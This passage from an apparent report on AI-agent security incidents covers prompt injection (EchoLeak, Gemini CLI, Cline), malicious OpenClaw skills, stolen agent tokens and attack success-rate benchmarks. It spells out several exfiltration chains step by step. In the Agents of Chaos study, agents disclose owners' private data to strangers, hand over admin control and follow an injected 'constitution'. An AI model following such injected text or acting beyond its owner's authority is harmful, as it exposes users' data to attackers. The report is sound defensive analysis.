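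Gambit's follow-up technical report in April described a campaign against nine agencies from December to mid-February and added 15.5 million vehicle records to the list, according to Live Science's *Hackers used AI to steal hundreds of millions of Mexican government*. A summary by the security company SOCRadar puts the claimed total for Mexico City at about 220 million civil records.

These figures can't be counts of people, because Mexico has roughly 130 million inhabitants and Mexico City about nine million. A tax register can include companies, dead taxpayers and duplicates, and a civil registry has separate entries for a person's birth, marriage and death. Even if Gambit's totals are right, the number of living people affected must be well below 195 million.

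The agencies confirmed much less:

| Body | Claim | Official response |
|---|---|---|
| Federal tax authority | 195 million taxpayer records | Reviewed its access logs and found no evidence of a breach |
| National electoral institute | A breach, with voter records among the stolen data | Had identified no breach or unauthorised access in recent months |
| State of Jalisco | A breach of state systems | Denied it and said only federal networks were affected |
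| National digital agency | None reported against the agency itself | Made no comment on the breaches |

The last response comes from an earlier version of the Bloomberg story in Claims Journal (2026), which also mentions a December government statement about breaches at various public institutions. It is unclear whether the investigation into those breaches concerned the same intruder. TV Azteca reported that the digital agency admitted valid usernames and passwords were misused in a leak that came to light before Gambit's findings. Nobody has established a link between that leak and what Gambit found, so adding the two together would be a mistake.

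An intrusion of some kind almost certainly took place. Anthropic investigated, disrupted the activity and banned the accounts, which it would have been very unlikely to do if the intrusion were invented. Check Point Research's *AI Threat Landscape Digest March April 2026* (2026) contrasts the case with an espionage campaign that Anthropic disclosed in November 2025, which outside researchers disputed because the company published no technical traces. The Mexican case has a recovered forensic record. The tax authority's denial is weak counter-evidence, because the intruder had asked for logs to be deleted and a login with a stolen password can look ordinary. But none of this supports the figure of 195 million, which still rests on Gambit's analysis.

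If the figure is even roughly right, the theft could well be catastrophic. The intruder also targeted national identity numbers and biometric data, according to Thomson Reuters, and people can't replace their fingerprints. The theft would still not count as a breach caused by system-level permissions, because no Mexican agency had given Claude any access.

### The Spanish notification and Bell Canada

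On 15 September 2026 the AEPD announced the first notification it had received of an attack carried out by an AI agent. A third party ran the agent, using a well-known language model, according to TIC's en la Web's *La AEPD registra el primer ataque con agente de IA* (2026). Headlines such as Constantin's *Spain logs its first data breach by an AI agent* (2026) could wrongly suggest that a company's own assistant had misbehaved. The agent logged in, explored an application on its own, altered personal data and opened invoices. Under the Luxembourg guidance, this breached both integrity and confidentiality, and only the invoices clearly count as exposure.

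According to Noticia's *В Испании расследуют первую атаку ИИ на персональные данные*, the agent entered with valid credentials and then looked for weaknesses inside the application. If those credentials had belonged to an agent the company itself deployed, this would be a mixed case. The AEPD stressed that this account of events came from the affected organisation and still needed checking, and Townsend (2026), in *First Agentic AI Data Breach Reported to Spanish Regulator*, describes the agent's role as alleged. Qué!'s *El primer ciberataque de IA en España ya está en la AEPD* (2026) reported the next day that neither the company nor the model was publicly known.

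"First" means the first that an organisation described to the regulator as involving an agent. Earlier victims may not have known that an agent was involved, since an agent with a valid password leaves much the same traces as a person. Vázquez Paredes (2026), in *La Agencia Española de Protección de Datos notifica el primer ataque*, reports the regulator's view that AI creates no new threats but makes known techniques faster, larger in scale and more adaptable.

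Bell Canada described the intruder who broke into its systems on 17 November as "agentic". According to Faisal (2026), in *Bell Canada Says an 'Agentic' AI Attacker Stole Business Customer Data*, the intruder reached a pre-production copy of the platform on which Bell orders circuits for business customers. Bell doesn't know who was responsible, and its description is so far the only evidence that an agent was involved. Bell hasn't explained what it meant by "agentic" or how it reached that conclusion. A company might infer an agent from the speed and pattern of the commands, but a human with good scripts can also be fast.

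The stolen data included names, job titles, business contact details, the titles of support tickets and some network addresses. Bell said it included no credentials, attached files or highly sensitive personal information. The company has not said how many customers were affected, so the breach could exceed the threshold of 1,000 organisations if ticket titles and network addresses count as confidential. It is far from catastrophic on the other measures. The most likely harm is fraud by people who pose as Bell and know which circuits a customer has ordered, and the company has warned its customers to watch for impostors.

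## Manipulated instructions

When the wholesaler's agent searched the mailbox for earlier reminders, it read text that customers had written. Any of them could have attempted a prompt injection by including an instruction to the agent. An outsider doesn't need a password to do this because the agent already has access.

### Why a model can't reliably tell instructions from data

Databases once had a similar weakness, known as SQL injection. If a website pastes a visitor's text into a database command, the visitor can write part of the command. Programmers solved this by sending the command and the visitor's text to the database separately. The database then treats the text as a value to look up, whatever it contains.

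A language model receives the operator's instructions, the user's request and the customer's email as one sequence of tokens, with no separate channel for instructions, and predicts the next token. ITPro's *NCSC issues urgent warning over growing AI prompt injection risks* quotes an expert at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) as saying that inside a model "there is only ever 'next token'".

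Software marks where the user's words end and a tool's output begins, and developers train models to distrust instructions in tool output. But models learn this distrust from examples and nothing enforces it, so an attack phrased unlike anything in training may still work. A model trained to ignore all instructions in documents would fail at legitimate tasks, such as when a manager asks it to deal with the requests in an email. Which sentences count as instructions depends on what the user meant, and the model has to guess that.

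The NCSC's *Prompt injection is not SQL injection* calls models "inherently confusable" and tells designers to treat prompt injection as a risk that no product can fully remove. Some designers try to separate instructions from data in the software around the model.

### The compiler at Tymshare

A confused deputy is a program that is tricked into using its legitimate authority for someone who lacks that authority. The name comes from *The Confused Deputy* (1988), in which the programmer Norm Hardy described an accident at Tymshare, a company that rented out computer time.

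Tymshare's customers could run a compiler, which turns source code into a working program, and could name a file to receive its debugging output. The compiler also recorded statistics in a file in its own directory, so the engineers gave it permission to write to files there. That directory also held the company's billing records. One customer learned the billing file's name and told the compiler to write the debugging output to it. The operating system checked the compiler's permission and allowed the write, and the billing records were lost.

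The compiler had authority from both the customer who ran it and the engineers who installed it, but it could not specify which authority it was using when it opened a file.

| At Tymshare | At the wholesaler |
|---|---|
| The compiler | The agent |
| The licence to write in the compiler's directory | The database login and the mail token |
| A customer who runs the compiler | Anyone who emails the firm |
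| The name of the billing file, given as the place for output | A sentence in an email that asks for payroll data |
| The operating system checks the compiler's licence and allows the write | The database checks the agent's login and returns the rows |
| Billing records destroyed | Payroll records exposed |

Hardy pointed out that the debugging code was correct when the programmers wrote it and became wrong only when the engineers added the licence. Agents can go wrong in the same way. An agent that reads mail and drafts replies may be fairly harmless. Once its operator adds a database login, any incoming email could contain a request for the database, even though nobody has changed the mail tool.

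The comparison has limits. A Tymshare customer could supply only a file name, and the compiler then did exactly what its code specified. Someone who emails an agent can write anything, which gives them far more ways to mislead it. But unlike the compiler, an agent may refuse a suspicious request.

Hardy's remedy was the capability, an object that identifies a file and authorises its holder to use it. A customer without a capability for the billing file could not have passed one to the compiler. This works for a compiler because its programmer knows whose authority each line of code should use. In an agent, by contrast, the model chooses the next step based on a context that mixes everyone's text.

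### Willison's three conditions

The programmer Simon Willison (2025), in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, named three conditions that together let an attacker steal data through an agent:

- The agent can read private data.
- It is exposed to untrusted content, meaning text or images that an attacker could control.
- It can communicate with the outside in a way that could carry the data.

The wholesaler's agent meets all three conditions because it reads the accounts, receives mail from strangers and sends messages. A single tool can also meet all three. Willison's example is a tool server for GitHub, the code-sharing site, that could read public bug reports and private code, and publish proposed changes.

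An agent with no access to private data has nothing worth stealing. But operators tend to judge an agent's access by its task rather than by everything it can reach. An agent that only sorts public bug reports seems to have no private data, but the machine it runs on may have a cloud credential stored in a file.

An outsider has no way to instruct an agent that reads no untrusted content. Keeping such content away from an agent is hard in an office. The wholesaler could stop its agent from reading mail, but the customer table also contains text from outsiders, such as delivery notes that customers typed into an order form.

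If the agent has no way to send data out, an injected instruction could make it fetch the payroll table, but the outsider would never see the table. Staff might see it if the agent copied it into a shared document. Many tools that don't look like a way to send data out can still do so, because any request to a web address can include data in the address itself.

An outsider can steal data by prompt injection only if all three conditions are met, though each is easier to meet than it sounds. Stolen credentials or an agent's own mistakes can expose data when fewer are met.

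Willison's claim that an attacker can "easily" trick an agent that meets the conditions was fair for many products in 2025, but it is too strong for the best models of 2026, which refuse most attempts. Willison lists 14 earlier cases in products from OpenAI, Google, Microsoft, Slack and others. The vendors promptly fixed almost all of them, usually by closing the route data could leave by. No vendor can do this for users who combine tools from several makers.

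### EchoLeak

Microsoft 365 Copilot answers employees' questions using their own mail and files. In January 2025, researchers at Aim Security, a security company, found a way to steal data through it and reported it to Microsoft. They called it EchoLeak. Reddy and Gujral (2025), in *EchoLeak*, describe how it worked:

1. The attacker sends an employee an email that looks like normal business but contains instructions for Copilot.
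2. The employee later asks Copilot a question about work. Copilot retrieves relevant material, including the attacker's email.
3. Following the email, Copilot adds an image to its answer. The image's web address contains confidential details from the material it has retrieved.
4. The employee's software loads the image automatically, and the request delivers the details to the attacker's server.

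The employee would have seen at most a broken image. Copilot could not send email on its own, but the attack could still send data out. It got past Microsoft's filter for injected instructions, its filter for outgoing links and its list of sites from which images could load. Security researchers call such an attack "zero-click" because the victim doesn't have to open or click anything, although here the employee still had to use Copilot.

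Microsoft fixed the flaw on its own servers in May and published an advisory on 11 June. The advisory's one-sentence description, reproduced in GCVE's *CVE-2025-32711* (2025), says that the flaw "allows an unauthorized attacker to disclose information over a network". Microsoft rated the flaw's severity 9.3 out of 10, while the US National Vulnerability Database rated it 7.5. The researchers showed that data could be stolen, but no theft is known. Three days after the advisory, the US cybersecurity agency CISA recorded no exploitation, and Microsoft also said that nobody had exploited the flaw, according to SC Media's *Microsoft 365 Copilot ‘zero-click’ vulnerability enabled data exfiltration*.

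Reddy and Gujral call EchoLeak the first known case in which a prompt injection caused data exfiltration from a production system. Willison's list of such attacks goes back to April 2023, so "first" can only apply to attacks that don't require the user to click anything.

Each successful attack would have leaked little data, because Copilot could leak only what it had retrieved for one answer and a web address usually holds a few thousand characters at most. But CISA judged that the attack could be automated, and Reddy and Gujral report that more than 10,000 businesses were using Copilot by mid-2024. An attacker who emailed staff at all of them and succeeded at one in ten would have taken data from about 1,000 organisations. That would meet the proposed threshold for a catastrophic breach if the data was confidential.

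### From a bug report to a cloud project

A copy of Gemini CLI, Google's open-source coding agent, read and labelled incoming issues, mostly bug reports, in the agent's public GitHub repository. Anyone with a GitHub account could file an issue. *A WIF Of Fresh Access* (Lisichkin, 2026), a report for Pillar Security, shows how such an issue could lead to control of a Google Cloud project.

Google had meant to limit this agent to two tools, one for reading files and one for printing text, but the list was under an old setting name that the current version of the software ignored. Because the workflow also ran with approval prompts switched off, the software allowed every tool, including an unrestricted shell.

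A file on the same machine held a cloud credential. An attacker who used an issue to get the agent to run a shell command could therefore obtain this file and log in as the workflow's service account. That account could impersonate any other service account in the project, including one with Editor rights, which cover most of a project's resources. In terms of the reach calculation, an agent that read text from strangers was two credentials away from those resources.

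Lisichkin first tried to get the credential with only the two permitted tools. The agent printed about 900 of the token's more than 3,000 characters, then stopped following the instructions. The full attack worked in a laboratory copy of the workflow, but Lisichkin had loosened the agent's standing instructions so it would reliably try the command. The test therefore shows how much damage the permissions allowed, but gives little evidence of how often Google's own agent would have obeyed.

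No customer data was stolen. Google said the project was a sandbox used only for sorting issues, and it made the main fixes within a week of the June report. But the script that granted the excessive permission was part of Google's recommended setup for other organisations, some of which may have run it in projects with real data.

*The one about AI guardrails, container escapes, and supply-chain trust* (Maher, 2026) describes the components as "all doing exactly what they were configured to do". This is true of the cloud permissions but not of the tool list, which had no effect. An operator who checked the settings file would have concluded that the agent had no shell.

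Google had tried to block this kind of attack before. SecurityWeek reported an earlier flaw, also found by Pillar, that could have let an injected instruction steal secrets from the system that builds Gemini CLI. An attacker could have used those secrets to change the code that Google ships to every user. At least eight other Google repositories had the same vulnerable workflow. This was again a demonstration, not an actual theft. On 24 April, Google made the software enforce the list of permitted tools, but only for workflows that used the setting's new name. Those that used the old name stayed vulnerable until June.

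### Agents of Chaos

The attackers in those cases had to disguise their instructions. *Agents of Chaos* (Shapira, Wendler and colleagues, 2026) studied what happens when people simply talk to an agent that belongs to someone else. Over two weeks, twenty AI researchers tried to make six agents misbehave.

The agents ran on OpenClaw, each on its own virtual machine, with an email account and access to the chat service Discord. They had unrestricted shell access, some with administrator rights, and could rewrite their own standing instructions. Four, including Ash and Jarvis, used Kimi K2.5, a Chinese open-weight model. The other two, Doug and Mira, used Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. Each agent had an owner who was supposed to be in charge of it.

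The agents disclosed the following to researchers who were not their owners:

| Agent | What it disclosed | How the researcher got it |
|---|---|---|
| Ash | Senders and subjects of 124 emails, then the full text of nine that had nothing to do with the researcher | Claimed to be in a hurry and asked for a list in a convenient format |
| Jarvis | Emails with a Social Security number, a bank account number and medical details | Asked for whole emails, after Jarvis had refused a direct request for the number |
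| Doug | Its owner's private email address | Asked for a meeting with the owner, which Doug refused to arrange |
| Mira | Lists of the files on its machine | Asked |

The researchers planted fictional personal details in Jarvis's mailbox for the test. Jarvis refused to disclose the number when asked for it specifically, but included it when answering a larger request that didn't mention it. A filter that looks for suspicious requests would probably allow the larger request too.

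These disclosures are confused deputy problems, because the agents used their own access on behalf of people who had none. They weren't prompt injections in the strict sense, since none of them needed hidden instructions.

A researcher changed their Discord display name to that of the owner of Ash, an AI agent. In the channel where the researcher and Ash had already been talking, Ash checked the account's permanent ID and refused the researcher's requests. In a new private channel, it accepted the display name as proof of identity, deleted its memory files and gave the researcher administrative control.

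In the second attack, a researcher persuaded Ash to help write a "constitution" for the Discord server and save a link to it in its memory. The researcher could edit the document at any time, and later added instructions disguised as holidays and a list of banned members. Ash then removed people from the server and tried to get other agents to shut down. It also shared the link with other agents without being asked. This prompt injection could work days after the conversation that set it up, so Willison's three conditions don't have to occur in the same session. For example, an agent can read and save hostile text on Monday, then open private data on Thursday.

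Many attacks failed. One agent rejected more than 14 variants of fake system commands, as well as instructions hidden in encoded text and in an image. The agents also refused to forge an email sender or tamper with stored emails.

Shapira and colleagues looked for weaknesses and didn't try to measure how common they were. Six agents are too few to compare models, and a careful company wouldn't let strangers directly message an agent with shell access. But the study shows that an agent can pass many tests and still have a weakness that a persistent person will find. Several researchers failed to impersonate Ash's owner before one succeeded by opening a private channel.

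### How often attacks succeed

Early benchmarks used fixed sets of attacks. AgentDojo, from 2024, gave agents routine tasks in settings such as banking and travel, with 27 malicious tasks planted in the material they read. *Owner-Harm* (Zhang and Jiang, 2026) used it to test a safety filter that had caught all 176 harmful scenarios in a benchmark of criminal requests. The filter stopped only four of the 27 planted tasks. An instruction to send money or an email looks harmless unless it is compared with what the user asked for.

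AgentDojo is now mainly of historical interest as a test of models, because developers can train a model to resist known attacks. Real attackers change an attack that fails, so newer tests use people or programs that adapt their attacks over several attempts.

The number of attempts makes a large difference. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, the chance of at least one success in n attempts is

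1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If each attempt has an independent 1% chance of success, the chance that at least one of 50 attempts succeeds is 1 − 0.99⁵⁰, or about 39%. Sending 50 emails costs an attacker almost nothing.

Most published figures concern Anthropic's models. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* and *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* report results from tests by the security company Gray Swan. VentureBeat examined Anthropic's own measurements for Opus 4.6 and later for Opus 4.8. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) gives OpenAI's results.

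| Model | Test | Attempts | Attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 (late 2025) | Gray Swan, strong attacks | 1 | 4.7% |
| | | 10 | 33.6% |
| | | 100 | 63% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | Operating a computer through its screen, no safeguards | 1 | 17.8% |
| | | 200 | 78.6% |
| | The same, with safeguards | 200 | 57.1% |
| | Restricted coding environment, no safeguards | 200 | 0% |
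| Claude Opus 4.8 (2026) | Coding, adaptive attacker, no safeguards | 1 | 7.03% |
| | The same, with safeguards | 1 | 2.09% |
| | Gray Swan, general test | 15 | 5.5% |
| Claude Opus 5 (2026) | Gray Swan, general test | 15 | 2.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (August 2026) | OpenAI, instructions in outside content | Average rate | 3.77% |

Opus 4.8 looks more vulnerable to attacks during coding tasks than Opus 4.6, but the attacks and environments may have differed, so the two figures can't be compared. Success rates also depend on the setting. Attacks on Opus 4.8 in a web browser succeeded about 31% of the time before safeguards, according to VentureBeat, more than four times the rate in coding. GPT-5.6 Sol failed on about 0.05% of attacks sent directly through chat, so a low figure may describe a different threat from the one an agent faces when reading email.

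The formula overstates how much repeated attempts help an attacker. For Opus 4.5, a 4.7% success rate on one attempt would imply 38% after ten attempts and 99% after 100, but Gray Swan measured 33.6% and 63%. The likely reason is that attempts aren't independent, because some scenarios are easy to attack and others resist almost every attack. Suppose half of all scenarios have a success rate of 2% per attempt and the other half can't be attacked at all. The average is still 1%, but after 50 attempts the attacker succeeds in about 32% of scenarios, not the 39% given by the formula, and more attempts can never raise that above 50%.

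An attacker who wants as much data as possible can send the same email to many companies and steal from whichever ones it works on. If the attacker emails 10,000 companies and the success rate is 1%, the attack succeeds at 100 of them on average. The actual number could be far from 100 because many companies run the same model in the same product, so the same email may work at thousands of them or at almost none.

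### Whether better models are closing the gap

The evidence of progress comes mainly from Opus 5. Attacks on its browser agent failed in all 129 of Anthropic's test scenarios, and The Decoder suggested that the problem may be solved for browsers. On Gray Swan's general test, the share of attacks that succeeded within 15 attempts was almost two thirds lower than for Opus 4.8. Other models seem to be improving too. Anthropic reported that Mythos 5 had the best result so far on Gray Swan's benchmark, and *Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1* describes further improvement in the models that followed.

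Gray Swan's tests provide some outside confirmation, although the company works closely with the laboratories. A 2026 paper on a large public prompt injection contest (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues) had co-authors from OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta, and from the US and UK governments' AI testing bodies.

Sceptics reply that security depends on the attacks that get through. Willison regards a filter that stops 95% of attacks as a failure, since in web security an attacker will keep trying until something works. According to The Decoder, OpenAI conceded in December 2025 that prompt injection may never be fully solved. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK NCSC Raises Alarms Over Prompt Injection Attacks* reports that the NCSC advises reducing the risk and the impact, and considering not using a language model where a system can't tolerate the remaining risk.

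The figures show progress, and a single attempt against one of the better-defended agents of 2026 will usually fail, but they don't show that the problem is solved. Even if the 129 browser scenarios were a random sample of what agents meet online, zero successes would be statistically compatible with a true rate of up to about 2.3%. The result also applies to Anthropic's own software, and an operator who runs the same model in another program may not have the same safeguards. Fifteen attempts is a low limit for an attacker who can automate them, and the success rate can be much higher after 200, as it was for Opus 4.6.

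Anthropic and OpenAI have released newer models since these tests, and those may well resist attacks better. But the tests in the table measure how often attacks succeed against one agent at a time. The risk of a breach at a thousand companies depends more on whether a single email that works on one company's agent would also work on all the others.

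## Compromised tools and stolen credentials

A malicious email that hijacks one company's agent may fail against another's. But an intruder who steals the tokens of a thousand agents can use most of them, because a token usually works for whoever holds it.

Outsiders can also get an agent's access through a tool, plug-in or software package that the operator trusts. If its maker is malicious, or someone has altered it, malicious code in it can run with the agent's access once the operator installs it. Outsiders can also break into a vendor that stores credentials for its customers' agents, then use those credentials to log in to the customers' mailboxes and databases directly, even if the agents are switched off. Approval prompts don't prevent this, because the thief's requests never pass through the agent.

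### Malicious skills for OpenClaw

A skill installed in OpenClaw can use everything the agent can, including its files, shell and logged-in accounts. Unit 42 found no separation between a skill's instructions and the agent's authority. The Hacker News (2026) reported in February that almost anyone could upload a skill to ClawHub, the marketplace for OpenClaw skills.

That month, Koi Security documented 341 malicious skills on ClawHub. Bitdefender, another security company, found malicious code in about 17% of the skills it analysed from the platform's first weeks. VirusTotal (2026), a malware-scanning service, linked 314 malicious skills to a single publisher. These counts probably overlap, so the total may be well below their sum.

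A typical malicious skill worked like this:

1. It posed as something useful, such as an assistant for cryptocurrency trading, and listed a "prerequisite" for it to work.
2. The prerequisite was a command in encoded form, sometimes on a separate web page so that the attacker could change it later.
3. The command downloaded a program from the attacker's server.
4. The program collected browser passwords, keys for logging in to other machines, and the keys to cryptocurrency wallets and exchange accounts.

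Accounts differ on who ran the command. Unit 42 describes the agent following the instructions, while a researcher quoted by The Hacker News said the skills persuaded users to run it themselves. Tricking users into running a command is an old technique, and the skills would only be a new way to deliver it. But if the agent ran the command, the attacker did not have to trick anyone after the skill was installed.

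ClawHub responded by having VirusTotal screen its skills, but Unit 42 still found five harmful ones available between February and May. One began with a malicious command followed by 22 megabytes of padding, which made the file too large for many scanners to process. Another, called money-radar, downloaded a list of about 60 financial products from its publisher's website whenever someone used it, and told the agent to recommend them through referral links so that the publisher would earn commissions. The publisher could change the list at any time, so a scan at upload can't establish what such a skill will do later.

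Unit 42 gave no count of victims or losses. The number of malicious skills is a poor measure of the harm, since some may have had hardly any users. Each installation mainly endangers one person's machine and accounts, so a mass exposure would require either a very popular skill or a victim with access to a large company's data.

Some thieves now look specifically for agents' credentials. The security blog ai.rud.is (2026) described an intruder working through a list of places where developers' machines keep secrets, including the configuration files of the AI programs Claude Desktop, Cursor and Aider, as well as keys for Amazon's cloud. Some of the cloud keys were decoys that raised an alarm when used. On 29 August, the machine that had taken them made nineteen requests to Amazon's service for running AI models, so this thief may simply have wanted free computing.

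### The altered Cline package

The compromise of Cline, a coding agent, has a more complete public record. Programmers install its command-line version from npm, a public library of software packages. Cline's *Post-mortem* (2026) traces the compromise to December 2025, when the company set up an agent running Anthropic's Claude to sort incoming bug reports on GitHub. Anyone could file a report, and the agent could run shell commands. Lisichkin later found much the same setup at Gemini CLI, but in Cline's case someone used a stolen credential against the company.

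On paper, the agent's permissions were narrow. It could read Cline's code and write on bug reports, but could not change the code. An attacker could get around this in four steps:

1. The attacker files a bug report with an instruction in its title, and the agent runs the attacker's program.
2. The program floods a cache, a store of files that GitHub keeps to speed up later jobs. Above 10 gigabytes, GitHub discards older entries, and the attacker puts altered files in their place.
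3. Cline's nightly release job, which shares the cache, loads the altered files and runs the attacker's code.
4. The release job has access to the tokens for publishing Cline, so the attacker's code can copy them.

The security researcher Adnan Khan reported this weakness to Cline on 1 January, but the company did not act until he made it public on 9 February. On 28 January, according to an analysis by the security firm grith.ai quoted by Krebs on Security, an attacker filed a bug report whose title resembled a performance report and contained an instruction to install a package.

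Cline removed the vulnerable workflows within 30 minutes of Khan's disclosure and began replacing its tokens. However, it deleted the wrong npm token, and the management page it checked showed no active ones. On 17 February, someone used the token that was still active to publish a version of Cline that also installed OpenClaw.

The altered version stayed up for about eight hours. *A GitHub Issue Title Compromised 4,000 Developer Machines* (2026) reports about 4,000 downloads. The number of developer machines could be lower, since automated systems may account for some of the downloads. StepSecurity, a company that monitors software packages, pointed to two warning signs. The release came from a person's account instead of Cline's automated pipeline, and it lacked the usual signed record of its origin.

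There were no confirmed data losses. Cline compared the altered package with the previous one, found the program itself unchanged, and reported that nobody had taken user data. It considers the surprise installation of OpenClaw harmless, while Krebs on Security emphasises that OpenClaw has full system access. Cline is probably right about the actual damage, since an agent that nobody has set up has no tokens of its own. But the same npm token would have let the intruder send a password stealer to everyone who updated during those eight hours.

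Cline accepted that the arrangement had been a mistake, writing that giving a model shell access while it reads strangers' text is "functionally equivalent to giving every GitHub user shell access".

### Salesloft Drift and Klue

Drift, the sales chatbot owned by Salesloft, had OAuth tokens for its customers' Salesforce accounts, where companies keep records of clients, deals and support requests.

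*Widespread Data Theft Targets Salesforce Instances via Salesloft Drift* (Larsen, Lin and colleagues, 2025), a Google report, describes how an intruder used stolen Drift tokens from 8 August to at least 18 August 2025. The intruder first counted the clients, deals, users and support cases in each company's Salesforce account, and then exported large volumes of records. The intruder then searched the exports for passwords, Amazon cloud keys and access tokens for Snowflake, a data storage service. Google concluded that the main aim was to collect credentials.

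Support cases are a good place to look for credentials because people sometimes paste passwords or keys into them. The thief was carrying out the second round of the reach calculation with scripts rather than an agent.

Salesloft and Salesforce revoked all of Drift's tokens on 20 August. At first Salesloft believed that only customers who had connected Drift to Salesforce were affected. On 28 August, Google confirmed that the intruder had also used tokens for Drift's email integration to read mail in a very small number of Google accounts. Google then told Drift's customers to treat every token stored in Drift as potentially compromised. The mail tokens gave access only to accounts connected to Drift, not to other accounts at the same company.

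Austin Larsen of Google said more than 700 organisations were potentially affected. This is fairly close to the proposed threshold of 1,000 for a catastrophic breach, although the number of companies that lost confidential data may be lower. The count leaves out any organisation the thief entered later with passwords from the exports.

A theft at Klue, which sells information about competitors to sales teams, followed the same pattern in June 2026. According to the *Cybersecurity Alert* (2026) from FINRA, the self-regulatory body for American brokers, intruders entered Klue's systems with a stolen service-account credential and copied its customers' OAuth tokens. They then used scripts to export contact details, support cases and business reports from Salesforce, and sent victims extortion emails. More than a dozen organisations confirmed they were affected, including the password manager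 LastPass and several security companies. FINRA's account of the theft does not involve an AI agent.

### Context.ai and Vercel

Another stolen token came from a product made for agents. In June 2025, the startup Context.ai released an office suite whose agents could build presentations and spreadsheets and, with the user's permission, act in the user's other applications. An employee of Vercel, which hosts websites and web applications, signed up with a work account and granted "Allow All" permissions, according to Context AI's *Security Incident Response Statement* (2026).

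In March 2026, Context.ai discovered an intruder in its Amazon cloud environment. It hired the security firm CrowdStrike to investigate, informed one customer and closed the consumer product. It learned only in April, after Vercel supplied information, that the intruder had probably also taken users' OAuth tokens. Closing the product did not by itself cancel the tokens, because Google had issued them.

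According to Vercel (2026), the intruder used the employee's Google account to get into the employee's Vercel account, and then into one of Vercel's internal environments. There the intruder read environment variables (settings) of customers' websites, but only those that customers had not marked as sensitive. Marking a variable as sensitive prevents anyone from reading it later. Vercel advised customers to treat any passwords or keys among the unmarked variables as exposed.

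The permission one employee gave to one application thus exposed credentials for the systems of Vercel's customers, who had no dealings with Context.ai. Vercel warned them that deleting their accounts would not make them safe, because a stolen database password keeps working until someone changes it at the database.

Neither company has given a total for the damage. Vercel first reported that a "limited subset" of its customers was affected and later found a small number of additional accounts. It said the theft at Context.ai could affect hundreds of Context.ai's users across many organisations. Vercel closed the incident on 16 October.

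Vercel wrote that the incident originated at Context.ai. Context.ai said that Vercel was not its customer and that Vercel's settings had apparently allowed an employee to grant such broad access. Both can be right, since the attack depended on the theft of the token and on the broad access it gave.

### Composio

Composio is an integration platform where developers build agents and their users connect GitHub, Gmail or Slack accounts. An intruder broke in on 21 May 2026, apparently through one of Composio's own agents.

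Composio (2026) published an account of the break-in and updated it until 27 May. It describes four steps:

1. The intruder tried many combinations of exploits until one gave access to an internal "agentic tool". Composio used this tool to monitor its systems and report failures in its connectors, the programs that link it to other services.
2. The intruder used the tool to get greater access to the automated systems that repair broken connectors.
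3. The intruder then registered malicious tool definitions in the sandbox where Composio runs tools.
4. By combining these steps, the intruder gained further rights and was eventually able to run any code in the sandbox.

Each of these links was ordinary on its own, but together they led from a monitoring tool to the place where customers' tools run. A program that detects a broken connector is more useful if it can start a repair, and a repair system has to be able to change things.

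Composio also describes a different path, in which the intruder worked from the company's staging system, a copy of the product for testing. The intruder compromised certain employees' Gmail tokens and used them to get into some of the company's auxiliary systems. Those systems let users log in with a "magic link", which is emailed to them in place of a password prompt, so anyone who can read the mailbox can log in.

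The order of the two paths is unclear. Composio calls the agentic tool the "initial foothold", which suggests that the Gmail tokens came later, perhaps from the sandbox, but it gives no times for either event. An intruder who already had an employee's Gmail token could also have used a magic link to get into the monitoring tool, in which case the breach began with the stolen token and reached the agent later.

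Composio listed 5,042 leaked connections, with 5,001 to GitHub, 12 to Gmail and 29 to other services. Some of these were its own test accounts. The company estimated that the leak affected about 0.3% of all active connections, which implies a total of roughly 1.7 million. An intruder who had reached all of them could have obtained more than 300 times as many connections as were leaked.

The intruder also "likely had access to" a cache holding 5,241 API keys. Composio has not confirmed that anyone stole or used them. They could be more dangerous than the GitHub tokens, because a developer's API key works for that developer's whole project, which may serve many users. At the time, developers could switch off a setting that hides their users' access tokens, and someone with such a developer's key could presumably have collected the tokens of all that developer's users. After the break-in, Composio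 stopped its software from returning these tokens, whatever the setting.

The clean-up shows how hard it is to cancel credentials that one company stores for accounts at another:

- Composio deleted every API key created before the night of 22 May. Products whose developers had not yet switched to a new key stopped working.
- It revoked the tokens it could for about 100 services, and asked more than 50 other companies to look for exposed credentials on their side.
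- It could not revoke some connections, fewer than 5% of the total. Google, for example, refused such requests for some applications that a company's administrator had approved, so the administrator had to remove them.
- Deleting a connection in Composio did not necessarily cancel the token, so a user could delete it, see it disappear and still be exposed.

One of the leaked GitHub tokens gave access to Composio's own production code. The company disguised parts of its code so that the intruder could not use the stolen copy to find new weaknesses, and it had to take its dashboard offline during this work.

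Composio declined to say what data the intruder had read. A GitHub connection might give access to a student's homework or a bank's private code. The 5,001 connections could belong to a few hundred organisations or several thousand, so the break-in might meet the threshold of 1,000 organisations, but there isn't enough published evidence to tell.

Composio also believes that advanced AI systems probably helped the intruder, who moved very fast and seemed to know the company's systems well. Sophos' *AI Security 2026* (2026) notes that proving an attacker used AI remains difficult. Sophos could prove it in one unusual case because the attacker's development framework was still on a device, which is stronger evidence than speed alone. An intruder's use of AI would not show whether Composio's own agent was a weak point.

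### Credentials inside prompts

A thief can also look for credentials at the companies that run the models. An agent resends its context to the provider at every turn, including any keys it has read.

The security company Dragos tested whether anyone was reading such text. Moore (2026) reports in *Three breaches, endless leaks* that Dragos sent about two million prompts to AI services and found breaches at three providers. *Data processing incidents at the inference providers behind OpenRouter* (2026) explains that each prompt contained a unique web link and a set of working Amazon cloud keys for an empty account. If someone tried a key, Dragos could tell which prompt it had come from.

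*Dragos planted 2m secrets in AI prompts and caught 3 hacked providers* (Constantin, 2026) describes a test that ran from July to November, with the earliest breach dating from mid-July. None of the three providers knew about the thefts until Dragos told them. In the largest theft, the intruders took every request Dragos had sent during a few short periods in late October, including a couple of hundred keys. Within hours they were trying some of the keys. They also looked for more credentials and attempted to create their own users in the accounts.

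Many customers had chosen services that promised zero data retention, meaning the provider doesn't normally store prompts after answering them, but an intruder inside the provider can copy prompts as they arrive. Constantin quotes Moore, who leads research at Dragos, as writing that a "privacy flag doesn't help when the attacker is already inside". Some planted links and keys also reached resellers and a Chinese AI laboratory, in some cases without any break-in.

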